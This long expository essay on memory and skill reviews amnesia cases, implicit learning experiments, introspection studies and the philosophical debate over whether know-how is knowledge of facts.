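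Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry later found, in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, that the unconscious process can also override a strategy, but that strategies give people the flexibility to succeed when that process goes wrong. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that the unconscious adjustment still levelled off over five days of practice. Mazzoni and Krakauer had concluded that this adjustment was independent of strategy, but *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* presents evidence that the two compete, because both respond to errors in the task.

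The adjustment does not fit Stanley and Krakauer's description of acuity very well. Acuity makes a movement more precise, but the adjustment changed the movement's direction and made people worse at the task. Stanley and Krakauer describe what happens in mirror drawing as adaptation, but this adjustment does not explain H.M.'s success well, because it tends to increase errors in a mirror.

In *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, a review that Krakauer co-wrote, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute over 90% of the learning in mirror-reversed tasks to deliberate strategies, based on people's reports of where they were aiming. They suggest that H.M. may have used such strategies within each session and then forgotten them. This supports the claim that mirror drawing involves explicit thought, but forgotten strategies would not explain why he improved from one day to the next.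 Perhaps results from healthy people making short cursor movements don't apply well to someone tracing a star, or perhaps practice turns a strategy into something that does not need to be remembered.

### L.S.J. and the facts that go with a skill

H.M. and D.A. had trouble forming new memories. Lonni Sue Johnson, known as L.S.J., also lost much of what she had known before her illness. Johnson, an artist, had drawn six covers for the *New Yorker*, played the viola in orchestras and piloted more than 400 flights. In 2007, viral encephalitis destroyed her hippocampus. She could not remember her wedding day, and she also lost general knowledge, including facts about the fields in which she had excelled. She could not identify the artists of famous works or name the companies behind familiar logos.

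In 2016, Emma Gregory, Michael McCloskey, Zoe Ovans and Barbara Landau reported that a woman with amnesia had largely kept her factual knowledge about her former skills. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes their tests. They asked her roughly 80 questions each on art, music, flying and driving. The questions covered techniques, equipment and terminology, such as how to remove excess paint from a watercolour or how to touch a string to produce a harmonic. They asked the same questions of people of similar age and experience, and of people with no experience in these fields.

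She scored nearly as high as the experienced people in art and driving. She did less well in music and aviation, though still considerably better than the novices. She could not name any famous composers, but she knew what the bridge of a viola is for. She could list the steps that keep a plane from stalling, although she had not flown since her illness.

These results are hard to reconcile with a clean split between facts and skills. L.S.J. answered questions in words, which is how researchers usually test declarative memory. But the knowledge she had kept was tied to her skills, and Landau said of this knowledge of "how to" that "it is declarative knowledge". If declarative memory were one store that amnesia damages evenly, the facts a painter uses should have been no better preserved than facts about painters.

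L.S.J. may have worked out her answers by imagining herself doing the activity, and so relied on procedural memory. That could explain how she knew where to touch a string or where to find the rudder controls. It is a less plausible explanation for her answers about terminology, because imagining a movement does not supply its name. Alternatively, she may have used the facts that go with her skills far more often than the names of artists, and heavily used facts may survive brain damage better. In that case, what she retained may have depended on how often she had used it rather than on whether it concerned a skill.

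Gregory and colleagues say that their findings fit Stanley and Krakauer's proposal. The findings show that factual knowledge can be closely tied to a skill, but the tests were oral, so they do not show that L.S.J. needed those facts to paint or play. Her case also concerns old knowledge, so it provides little evidence about whether an amnesic patient can build a new skill.

### Does needing instructions mean lacking the skill?

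One reply to Stanley and Krakauer is that some amnesic patients learn with very little instruction. *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia* (Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) is the broadest test of what these patients can learn. The researchers taught ten amnesic patients and 25 healthy people five new tasks modelled on real activities, including weaving on a loom, pouring water into narrow cylinders from a height, and following targets with a joystick that moved the cursor the wrong way. They tested both groups again after a day and after about two or three months, but only 10 to 16 of the healthy people, depending on the task, had complete results in the last round.

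The patients improved on all five tasks in the first session, with learning curves comparable to those of the healthy people. The next day, they answered only 15% of the questions about the tasks correctly, compared with 79% for the healthy group. The patients kept their improvement at weaving and at tracing moving shapes for months. Results for pouring and the joystick were mixed, and neither group retained a sequence of button presses.

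Cavaco and colleagues did give instructions for these tasks, however. They explained each one with the equipment in view, and designed the tasks so that both the goal and the way to reach it were apparent. Weaving had a five-step routine, which people practised with guidance before the first test, and the experimenter corrected any missteps. At the last visit, the patients still wove faster than they had at first, but they no longer made significantly fewer errors. They may have kept their speed while losing track of the steps, which would fit Stanley and Krakauer's view. But only nine patients had complete weaving results at that visit, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence.

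The serial reaction time task is a better example of learning without instruction, because researchers do not mention the repeating sequence and amnesic patients usually get faster at it anyway. But Tsay and colleagues point out that patients with severe amnesia can report fragments of the sequence, and argue that this knowledge accounts for much of the gain in speed. The task therefore poses some difficulty for Stanley and Krakauer but does not refute them.

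Another reply is that a person may need a reminder of the goal without lacking the skill. Suppose a concert pianist with amnesia forgets every few minutes that she is supposed to be giving a recital, so someone has to lead her to the piano and tell her what to play. If she then plays superbly, it would be strange to say that she has no skill at the piano. Stanley and Krakauer's comparison is with a tennis player who needs to be told what a racket is, what a backhand is and what the point of the game is. That player needs far more than a reminder of the goal, because a backhand is part of how the game is played.

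H.M. in the mirror task seems closer to the pianist. He had to be told what the task was, but he did not have to relearn how to work with a reversed view of his hand. D.A. is harder to classify. He could not show how to hold the tools, which is part of knowing how to use them, but he recovered much of what he seemed to have lost once one object was in the right place.

Stanley and Krakauer's account also has an internal difficulty. By his third day, H.M. had trained well past the level of a beginner, and once he had heard the instructions, he knew what to do to start. He could presumably also have drawn a bad star on purpose. During the session, then, he met both of their conditions for having a skill. They can answer that a skilled person does not need repeated instruction and keeps accumulating knowledge about the activity, but this adds a requirement about how long the knowledge lasts.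 On that reading, H.M. had a skill for an hour at a time, and his amnesia prevented him from keeping it or building on it.

Stanley and Krakauer predict that healthy people who keep practising with Roy and Park's tools will eventually outperform amnesic patients, even if both groups are equally good at making any given movement more precise. Healthy people would notice, for example, that a certain posture works better, and would remember to use it. This prediction could distinguish Stanley and Krakauer's account from its rivals. D.A. kept pace over three sessions, but that may be too short for healthy people's advantage to appear.

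### Krakauer's later view

In 2013, Stanley and Krakauer credited H.M. with little more than improved acuity. Krakauer's *The intelligent reflex* (2019) still stresses that H.M. received instructions, but says that with practice H.M. "was able to automatize the ability" and retained it across days. On this later account, H.M. could have kept a way of responding to the mirror that had begun as deliberate thought, which would explain how he could improve from day to day after forgetting his strategies.

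Krakauer supports this with experiments on a reflex that begins 50 to 100 milliseconds after a muscle is stretched, before a person can respond voluntarily. In 1981, David Marsden and colleagues had people hold a handle in their left hand that could suddenly pull them off balance, while their right hand either gripped a table or held a cup of tea. When the handle jerked, the reflex braced the right arm if the hand was gripping the table, but reversed if it was holding the cup, which kept the tea from spilling. The response suited the situation even though people had no time to choose it. Other studies have found that people can acquire new reflexes of this kind through practice.

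These results blur the distinction that Stanley and Krakauer drew between choosing an action and executing it, to which the philosopher Ellen Fridland had already objected. *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019) summarizes her view that intelligence extends even to fine movements, which respond to what a person perceives and to the opportunities of the moment. The reflex experiments support her insofar as they show that a fast, automatic response can be sensitive to a goal, but they do not show that the response involves knowledge of facts.

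Krakauer thinks the findings from amnesic patients show that Ryle and Stanley do not really disagree about know-how, because any complex task combines deliberate decisions with responses that were once deliberate or were always automatic. But Ryle and Stanley could accept everything he says about how skills develop and still disagree about whether an automatic response is a way of knowing a fact.

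His own example leaves the question open. He can type one of his cash-machine numbers without effort but can no longer recite it. If he watched his fingers, he could presumably read the number off the keys. Something similar may have happened to D.A., who remembered more about what a tool was for after using it.

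## Can healthy people learn a rule they cannot state?

Memory damage could explain why people with amnesia struggle to describe what they have learned, but some experiments seem to show that healthy people can also learn things they struggle to describe. In everyday speech, English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", but few could state a rule for the order of adjectives.

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" for picking up a regularity without intending to and without being able to state it afterwards. He studied it with invented rules, so that he knew exactly what there was to learn and nobody could know it beforehand. Psychologists have argued ever since about what people learn in such experiments and whether they are really unaware of it.

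### Artificial grammars

Reber's rules formed a finite-state grammar, a set of points joined by arrows. Each arrow adds a letter, and a route from the start to an end point spells a string. The grammar below is invented and smaller than Reber's, but works the same way.

| Point | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Start | M, then go to A; or V, then go to B |
| A | T, and stay at A; or V, then go to C |
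| B | X, then go to C |
| C | R, then go to B; or T, and stop |

These rules allow MVT, MTTVT and VXRXT. They exclude MXT, because X never follows M. They also exclude MVXT, although this is harder to see. V can follow M, but X can follow V only when V is the first letter of the string.

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes an experiment by Reber in which one group memorised strings from a grammar and another memorised random strings. The first group then judged whether each of 44 test strings followed the grammar's rules. They were right 79% of the time, well above chance, but could not report the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the grammar's abstract rules and used them to judge the strings.

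Some later results support the idea that people learn something abstract. In 1969 Reber switched people to a new set of letters while keeping the grammar the same, and their errors in recalling the strings did not increase. Gerry Altmann and colleagues had people look at strings of letters and then judge sequences of tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. People did better than chance, though seeing the letters first added only about five percentage points to their accuracy. They did much better when training and test both used letters or both used tones, so they must also have relied on memories of particular letters or tones.

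### The serial reaction time task

The serial reaction time task, which amnesic patients usually learn normally, comes from experiments that Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer published in 1987. Schwarb and Schumacher (2012), in *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*, give the procedure:

1. An asterisk appears in one of four positions on a screen, and the participant presses the matching button.
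2. The asterisk disappears, and half a second later another one appears.
3. For one group, the positions follow the sequence 4-2-3-1-3-2-4-3-2-1, which repeats ten times in each of eight blocks. For the other group the order is random, except that no position comes up twice in a row.

The people who saw the repeating sequence became faster and more accurate than those who saw a random order. According to Frensch and Miner (1994), this group also slowed down when a random order replaced the sequence, so they had learned more than how to press buttons quickly.

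However, 11 of the 12 people in the sequence group said they had noticed a sequence, so this experiment did not show that healthy people can learn without awareness. Nissen and Bullemer found such learning only in amnesic patients with Korsakoff syndrome. In 1989, Daniel Willingham and colleagues reported it in healthy people too. Their participants who said they had not been aware of any sequence still sped up more over 400 trials than Nissen and Bullemer's random group.

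Nissen and Bullemer also had healthy people count low-pitched tones while they pressed the buttons. While counting, people who saw the sequence were no faster than people who saw a random order, which suggests that learning it takes attention. Asher Cohen and colleagues could not replicate this. In their experiments, distracted people still learned sequences of the same general type, and failed to learn a sequence only when every position in it could be followed by more than one other position.

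### What a test of awareness has to do

Shanks and St. John reviewed the evidence for learning without awareness and found it unconvincing. They argued that a test of awareness has to meet two criteria:

- **Information criterion.** The test must ask for the same information that improved people's performance.
- **Sensitivity criterion.** The test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least be as sensitive to it as the performance test is.

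Researchers can easily fail to meet the information criterion, as an older experiment shows. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to say any words that came to mind, and murmured "umhmm" whenever they said a plural noun. People began to say more plurals but could not report the connection. In 1961, Don Dulany showed that they believed the experimenter wanted them to stay on the same topic. Someone who heard a murmur after "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", also a plural. This belief was wrong, but they were fully aware of holding it, and it explained why they said more plurals.

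Reber's participants may have been in a similar position, learning which pairs of letters were common and judging new strings by those pairs. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested this in 1990 with two types of incorrect string. Some contained a pair of letters that the grammar never produces, as MXT does in the invented example. Others, like MVXT, contained only permitted pairs but in a forbidden order. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 22 at spotting the forbidden pairs and only 7 at spotting the forbidden orders.

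Participants also knew the letter pairs consciously, or at least could recognise them. Of 25 pairs that had appeared in training, only three seemed less familiar to them than any new pair. Reber's own data are consistent with this. When he and Rhianon Allen asked people to justify their judgements in 1978, the most common reason was that a pair of letters was or was not allowed. People may have been unable to tell Reber the rules of the grammar because they had not learned any.

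The same problem affects the reaction-time experiments. In Nissen and Bullemer's sequence, positions 2 and 3 each come up three times in every ten, and positions 1 and 4 only twice. Someone who is readier for the more common positions will get faster without learning the order. Willingham and colleagues used the same sequence, so Shanks and colleagues repeated that experiment with an added control group, which saw the positions in random order but each as often as in the sequence. People who reported no knowledge of the sequence sped up no more than the control group.

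Jonathan Reed and Peder Johnson answered this objection in 1994. They trained people on a sequence in which each position depends on the previous two, then switched them to a different sequence of this type. In both sequences, each position and each simple transition was equally common. People still slowed down at the switch, so they must have learned something about the order. Schwarb and Schumacher report that sequences like these have become standard. People are also much less likely to notice them.

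The sensitivity criterion is harder to satisfy. Describing a rule requires recall, and people can usually recognise more than they can recall. Zoltan Dienes and colleagues therefore gave trained people the beginning of a string and asked which letters could come next. One analysis found this test more sensitive than the judgements about whole strings. If choosing the next letter requires conscious knowledge, people consciously knew at least as much as they showed in those judgements.

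But people might also choose the right letter because of knowledge they are not aware of, as Reber and his colleagues replied to a similar argument. Shanks and St. John think this unlikely when people have time to reflect, but admit that their assumption is strong and may be wrong. The conclusion therefore depends largely on which test researchers use. Those who rely on verbal descriptions may overlook conscious knowledge, while those who rely on recognition may mistake unconscious knowledge for conscious knowledge.

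Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans found a way around part of this problem. After people had practised a sequence of button presses, the researchers asked them to produce a sequence that avoided it. Anyone who knows the practised sequence consciously should be able to avoid it, so someone who keeps producing it is probably drawing on knowledge that they cannot control. Schwarb and Schumacher recommend the method but note that few researchers have used it.

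### One memory and two tests

A noisy awareness test can mislead even if it measures the right information. Suppose four people practise a hidden sequence, and each forms a single memory of it with a certain strength. Their responses get 10 milliseconds faster for each unit of strength. Their score on a short recognition test depends on the same memory, plus or minus luck, and a score of zero corresponds to pure guessing. All the numbers are invented.

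| Person | Memory strength | Speed-up (ms) | Luck on the recognition test | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 20 | −3 | −1 |
| Ben | 4 | 40 | −4 | 0 |
| Carla | 4 | 40 | +4 | 8 |
| Dev | 6 | 60 | +3 | 9 |

All four people have only one kind of memory, the same in each, and Ben's is exactly as strong as Carla's. A researcher who wants to study unconscious learning might still select Ann and Ben because they scored no better than guessing on the recognition test. Their responses sped up by 30 milliseconds on average, so they would seem to have learned the sequence without awareness. If all four took the recognition test again, Ann and Ben's bad luck would probably not recur, and on average they would score above zero.

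Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, made this argument by simulating 1,000 people. Each person's speedup and awareness test score both depended on a single memory strength, with separate random noise added to each. The average speedup was 100 milliseconds. People who scored at or below chance on the awareness test still sped up by about 70 milliseconds.

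They then looked for the same problem in real experiments on contextual cuing, in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some layouts repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. Afterwards, researchers usually ask them which layouts they have seen before, and call the learning implicit if their answers are no better than chance.

Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 awareness tests from 73 articles. In 78.5% of them, people's scores did not differ significantly from chance. This is weaker evidence of unconscious learning than it sounds, because if nobody had been aware of anything, about 95% or more of the tests should have come out that way. In the pooled results, people did slightly better than chance. The typical test had only 16 participants, enough to detect an effect of that size about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would have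 taken roughly 84 participants.

Many of the reported failures to find awareness were therefore probably false negatives. Vadillo and colleagues also conclude that participants' learning was conscious, but an average can't show that. A few people who recognise a few layouts could raise the average above chance even if others learned without recognising anything. The results also come from only one type of experiment. Vadillo and colleagues report that most of the individual results fitted a lack of awareness slightly better than its presence, though none fitted it strongly.

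A single memory cannot explain every finding, however. In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to make a simulated person on a computer friendlier by choosing how to behave towards it. A hidden formula determined its responses. With practice people got better at the task but no better at answering questions about how it worked. A detailed explanation of the formula improved people's answers but not their control of the simulated person.

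Together these results form a double dissociation, which a single memory strength cannot produce. Shanks and St. John accept that two kinds of knowledge may be involved, but suggest that both are conscious. In their view, practice teaches people which particular moves worked, while the explanation teaches them the formula. The questions were only about the formula. If they are right, the dissociation is between two kinds of content. Their view is plausible, but Berry and Broadbent did not ask people which moves they remembered.

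Some learning could be unconscious even if a single system does all of it. Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez proposed that all sequence learning produces the same kind of memory, but that only strong, stable memories become accessible to consciousness. Weaker ones can still speed up a response.

### Networks that learn sequences

Computer models have shown how a learner could follow a rule without storing a statement of it. The best-known type is the simple recurrent network, a small neural network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. Cleeremans and James McClelland used one in 1991 to model people's reaction times to a structured sequence. It works as follows:

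1. The network receives the current letter or position, along with a copy of its own internal state from the previous step.
2. It computes a new internal state, and from that a prediction of what comes next.
3. The training program compares the prediction with what actually comes next and slightly adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error.

In the invented grammar, a V at the start of a string must lead to X, but a V after M must lead to T or R. A network that received only the current letter could not tell these cases apart, but one that also receives the copied state can, because that state is different when M came before. After enough training, the network should give X a very low probability in MVXT, although it contains no explicit statement of the rule. To model reaction times, researchers assume that people respond faster to whatever the network predicts more strongly.

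These models weaken Reber's inference from accurate judgements to abstract rules, since a learner can make such judgements by gradually adjusting its predictions. They also show that a single learning process can reproduce people's performance. But these networks cannot describe what they have learned, so they cannot show whether people who learned in the same way could report it.

A good fit also doesn't show that people learn this way. Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson wrote a program that stored strings as chunks of a few letters and judged new strings by those chunks. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.935 with people's. People can report chunks like these, so a model with reportable contents fits the data well too. Transfer from letters to tones is hard to explain with either model in its simplest form, because what both store is tied to particular letters.

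### Is there a second system?

P. J. Reber (2013), who is not the Reber who coined the term "implicit learning", thinks psychologists should stop defining it by awareness. Healthy people usually form conscious and unconscious memories of the same experience at the same time, so testing their awareness cannot separate the two. He prefers to define each type of memory by the brain system that supports it. This gives more weight to evidence from patients, such as those who showed opposite results on the weather-prediction task. But it also changes the question, because learning that is implicit in this sense may come with full awareness of the rule.

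Other researchers have tried to improve the tests. *Regressive research* expands on the objection to selecting "unaware" people after the fact, and *Progressing, not regressing* offers a statistical correction that kept false positives at about 5% in simulations. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* proposes tests of whether every participant was unaware, because a group average can hide a few who were aware.

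By 2025 many specialists accepted that people can learn a sequence of button presses without being aware of it. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2025), in *How Implicit Sequence Learning and Explicit Sequence Knowledge Are Expressed*, call it one of the few cases on which researchers agree. Tsay and colleagues disagree in part, attributing much of the gain in speed to fragments that people can report. The evidence on artificial grammars is no more settled. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* reports three experiments that used reaction times to look for grammar learning and found none.

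Barth and colleagues also say there is no consensus on whether conscious and unconscious learning depend on separate systems. In their experiment, 123 people did the serial reaction time task, and the researchers told some of them the sequence in advance. They then used a mathematical model to estimate how long each stage of a response took. People who had not been told the sequence got faster at selecting and making the response, but not at perceiving the stimulus.

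Knowing the sequence changed this pattern only when the sequence was regular enough for people to plan ahead. When it contained random exceptions, people who knew it benefited in the same way as people who did not. If conscious knowledge always worked through a separate system, we would expect it to make a difference in both conditions. The result does not rule out a second system, though, because people who were told the sequence could still have learned it unconsciously during practice and relied on that learning.

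### Giving the wrong reasons for a choice

Reber's participants could say little about the rules, but in other experiments people readily give explanations of what they did that are wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects many such cases. In the most famous one, 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

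In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later named a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of people who gave the expected answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. In one of their studies, students read a disturbing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moved they were, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who had not seen the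 passage predicted that it would have had nearly the same effect. If people had been observing their own reactions, their reports should have been more accurate than these predictions.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in general. Critics soon added that they never clearly defined the mental processes people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as data. Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say while they work on a problem much more than their answers to later questions about why they did something.

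The reply *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study asked people about the causes of their decision, when introspection could only inform them about the decision itself. A shopper may truthfully report that the last pair felt smoothest to her, but she could not have found the influence of position by looking inward, because it shows up only in a comparison of many shoppers. This is a good reason not to draw general conclusions about introspection from the study. But the shoppers wrongly denied that position mattered, rather than saying they didn't know.

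The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine features, and then said how much weight they had given each feature. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Plunkett and colleagues used a similar design with language models.

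Earlier researchers may have underestimated people because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features, but only 40% of participants here did. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Excluding these participants lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82.

Nisbett and Wilson said that people report accurately when the real influence is obvious and plausible. The features of a home are both, so accurate reports in this task are compatible with their view. But Nisbett and Wilson also held that this accuracy comes from general theories about what influences people, not from introspection. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other people all of a participant's choices and paying them to work out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants, so the participants knew something about their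 choices that the choices alone did not show, though it may have been only a memory of deciding to go by size or price.

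## Does this evidence show that know-how is not knowledge of facts?

Some philosophers think that the findings on amnesia refute intellectualism. H.M. learned to trace a star in a mirror, they reason, although he could not retain facts about how to do it. If so, knowing how to trace the star cannot consist in knowing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in four steps:

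1. The procedural system is distinct from the declarative system.
2. The procedural system holds all motor know-how.
3. The declarative system holds all propositional knowledge.
4. Therefore, some know-how does not require propositional knowledge.

If a swimmer's procedural system holds all her know-how and her declarative system holds all the facts she knows, then no fact she knows can be part of her know-how. That would be enough to refute intellectualism. But it would not follow that she could know how to swim without knowing any facts, because she might need some facts to use what her procedural system holds, even though those facts aren't part of her know-how.

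De Brigard finds the argument in the work of four philosophers. In 2008 Charles Wallis called intellectualism "clearly and demonstrably false", arguing that skilled behaviour depends on the basal ganglia and motor areas, while knowledge of facts depends on the hippocampus and the inferior temporal lobe. In 2011 Michael Devitt cited research on people and animals and wrote that psychologists "speak with one voice" on the matter. That year Ephraim Glick took the evidence to support two sorts of knowledge, one more practical and the other closer to ordinary knowledge of facts. Jessica Brown said more cautiously in 2013 that know-how would not be a kind of propositional knowledge if procedural knowledge were the same as know-how and declarative knowledge the same as propositional knowledge. Much of the dispute is about whether they are the same.

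### Are the two systems separate?

De Brigard denies that they are. Besides the mixed results from amnesic patients, he points out that the hippocampus does much more than help people store facts. People with damage to it can have trouble telling complex scenes apart, imagining future events, and keeping combinations of items in mind for a few seconds. It also seems to record new associations whether or not a person is conscious of them, which is surprising if it belongs to a system for conscious recall. Psychologists have proposed several alternatives to Squire's classification, so De Brigard thinks Devitt was wrong to say that they all agree.

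This evidence counts against a strict division of the brain into procedural and declarative areas, but the case against intellectualism doesn't need one. Two abilities can use the same part of the body without one being a kind of the other, as tasting and speaking both use the tongue. The two systems don't have to be fully independent either. In 1985 Endel Tulving proposed that memory for events depends on memory for facts, which depends on procedural memory. If he was right, nobody could remember facts without a working procedural system, but someone could still acquire skills without remembering facts. That dependence doesn't help intellectualists, who hold that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts.

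De Brigard's stronger objection is that H.M. did learn some facts after his operation, although Wallis assumed that he could not form new declarative beliefs. Intellectualism requires a person to know only one fact for each thing they know how to do, namely that some way of doing it is a way for them to do it. Someone who could learn why a celebrity was famous might have learned a fact like that too. There is no direct evidence that H.M. did, and he learned facts slowly. Wallis's assumption is plausible, but the experiments do not prove it.

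Defenders of the argument could reply that intellectualism concerns memories of events, which H.M. could hardly form. De Brigard sees no reason to accept this. The fact that a certain way of moving the pencil works is not an event, and a person can know it without remembering when they learned it. Defenders could also say that H.M. learned his new facts through the procedural system, but that would undermine their case, because a system that can store facts about celebrities could also store facts about how to trace a star.

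### Is motor know-how entirely procedural?

Stanley and Krakauer reject the claim that the procedural system holds all motor know-how, because amnesic patients could not begin a task until someone told them what to do. Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science* (2019), reply that the patients kept the instructions in working memory, which stores information only for a short time, and they doubt that such information is knowledge. They also note that, according to Stanley and Krakauer, skilled people draw on a large and growing stock of knowledge, which these patients could not build up. If the patients acquired skills anyway, skill does not require such a stock.

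Neither reply is decisive. Someone who will forget a phone number in a minute does seem to know it while she is dialling. Stanley and Krakauer deny that the patients acquired skills, so the point about a growing stock of knowledge will persuade only people who already think the patients did. But Schwartz and Drayson are right that the patients' need for instructions is poor evidence about ordinary skill. At most, it shows that a person has to know what the task is, which is much less than the "ever-accumulating knowledge" Stanley and Krakauer have in mind.

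Ellen Fridland and Neil Levy avoid the problem by starting from a weaker premise, that know-how involves more than declarative knowledge. H.M.'s case easily fits this premise, since the instructions he heard do not explain why he improved from day to day. The conclusion is also weaker, because it allows know-how to include some knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept this conclusion, since they agree that practice improves motor acuity and that acuity is not knowledge.

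Yuri Cath argues that even this does not refute intellectualism, because the procedural element may be a prerequisite for know-how without being part of it. Someone who sees that a wall is red needs working colour vision to know this by looking, but her colour vision is not part of what she knows. Likewise, H.M. may have needed a trained motor system before he could know, in the practical way, that this is how to trace a star. Studies of patients are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because Cath, Fridland and Levy would all expect someone who lacks the procedural element to lack the know-how.

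Carlotta Pavese thinks the procedural element can belong to the knowledge itself. She extends her account of practical representation to motor representations, the brain's plans for carrying out movements. Schwartz and Drayson object that these plans operate too quickly for awareness and contain details that people do not grasp in thought, such as how the speed of a movement relates to its size. In 2019 Pavese described the plans as practical representations that do not involve concepts. This answers part of the objection, but it is still unclear how such a plan could be part of knowing a fact.

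### Do people have to be able to say what they know?

Intellectualists have the most reason to reject the claim that the declarative system holds all propositional knowledge. That claim implies that people can always put the facts they know into words, at least in principle. Devitt, Wallis and others conclude that a skill people cannot explain is not knowledge of facts. Their argument does not rely on evidence from brain damage.

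In 1968, Jerry Fodor distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing how to explain it, and remarked that giving an explanation "is itself a skill". Stephens and Felix (2020) quote the passage in *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, though they reject intellectualism. A swimmer who cannot explain her stroke lacks the skill of explaining, but her swimming may still depend on facts. Experiments on implicit learning partly support Fodor. People who could not state an artificial grammar's rules could often recognise its common letter pairs, so their difficulty was partly with putting what they knew into words.

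Fodor also thought people have "tacit knowledge", which they use without being able to state it. A computer multiplies by following a series of rule-governed steps, and he suggested that human abilities may work in the same way. *What a Theory of Knowledge-How Should Explain* (Bartels and May, 2015) shows how this answers Ryle's argument that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. If a person had to consider a relevant fact before doing anything intelligently, she could never act, because considering a fact can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. To do it intelligently, she would first have to consider another fact, and so on without end. But if her brain applies what she knows automatically, she does not have to consider anything first.

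People also use ordinary facts automatically. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) quotes Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob and pushing. He knows that this opens the door, and he acts on that knowledge without putting it into words, even silently. In *Problems with Intellectualism*, Fridland (2013) argues that automatic mechanisms still cannot give intellectualists an adequate account of skilful action. Her objection does not affect Ginet's point that people can act on a fact without formulating it. But most people can open a door, so his example does little to explain why one person's tennis serve is better than another's.

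Devitt doubts that skills involve stored facts or rules of any kind. A mechanical adding machine follows the rules of addition because of how its gears fit together, and it contains no statement of those rules. Devitt thinks human skills are probably like this. He adds that it would be "soft-minded anthropomorphism" to credit an ant with beliefs just because it can find its way back to its nest.

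Bartels and May argue that Fodor and Devitt are closer than they look, because both would count processes that operate below awareness as know-how. Fodor and Devitt disagree about whether these processes are propositional knowledge, which depends on whether it matters that the person is unaware of them. Bartels and May think it does matter, but object that Devitt only separates the knowledge people are aware of from the knowledge they aren't, without explaining why they are aware of one and not the other.

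Stanley argues that know-how is always expressible in a sense, provided that pointing is allowed. His boxer, for example, can act out his style and say that this is how he fights left-handers. Many ordinary facts can be expressed in the same way. Someone who picks up a wrench and says "This is the tool for the job" has expressed a fact, though nobody could learn it from her words alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that a single performance may show only part of a way of doing something. The boxer's way of fighting left-handers includes what he would do against a much taller opponent, which he can't point to while sparring with a short one.

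D.A., the amnesic patient who trained with novel tools, raises another difficulty. The boxer can act out his style on request, but D.A. mostly could not show how to use a tool until the experimenter had put the object it worked on in the right place. Once he was using the tool, he could presumably have said "This is how you do it." If that is enough, he could express his know-how, but only in the right surroundings. If the test requires showing it on request, he failed, even though he had become faster with practice.

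Robert Stalnaker gives a more general reply. Pavese reports in *Skill in Epistemology II* that, on his view, knowledge requires more than acquiring information in the right way. A person must also be able to use the information intelligently to guide action, and putting it into words is only one way of using it. Krakauer could type his cash-machine number but not recite it. Stalnaker could say that Krakauer knew the number because the information still guided his fingers. On this view, the declarative system does not hold all propositional knowledge, because some of it shows only in what people do.

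### What ball players believe about their own eyes

Some people give a wrong description of what they are doing. When ball players catch a ball, they make anticipatory saccades, quick eye movements that jump ahead of the ball, but they believe they are tracking it continuously.

Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson used this finding against intellectualism in 2016. The players know how to catch a ball, and they do it partly by looking ahead of the ball, but they do not believe that this is part of how they do it. Knowing a fact normally requires believing it, so the players seem to have know-how without knowing the corresponding fact. Fodor's distinction between doing and explaining is less help here than with the swimmer, because the players have the words to describe what they do and are mistaken about something quite simple.

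Pavese replies that a person can hold both a true and a false belief about the same thing. She uses a well-known philosophical example in which someone believes that a man called Ortcutt is honest but, seeing him without recognising him, correctly believes that *that man* is a spy. In the same way, a player could correctly believe that *this* is a way for her to catch the ball while being wrong about what it involves.

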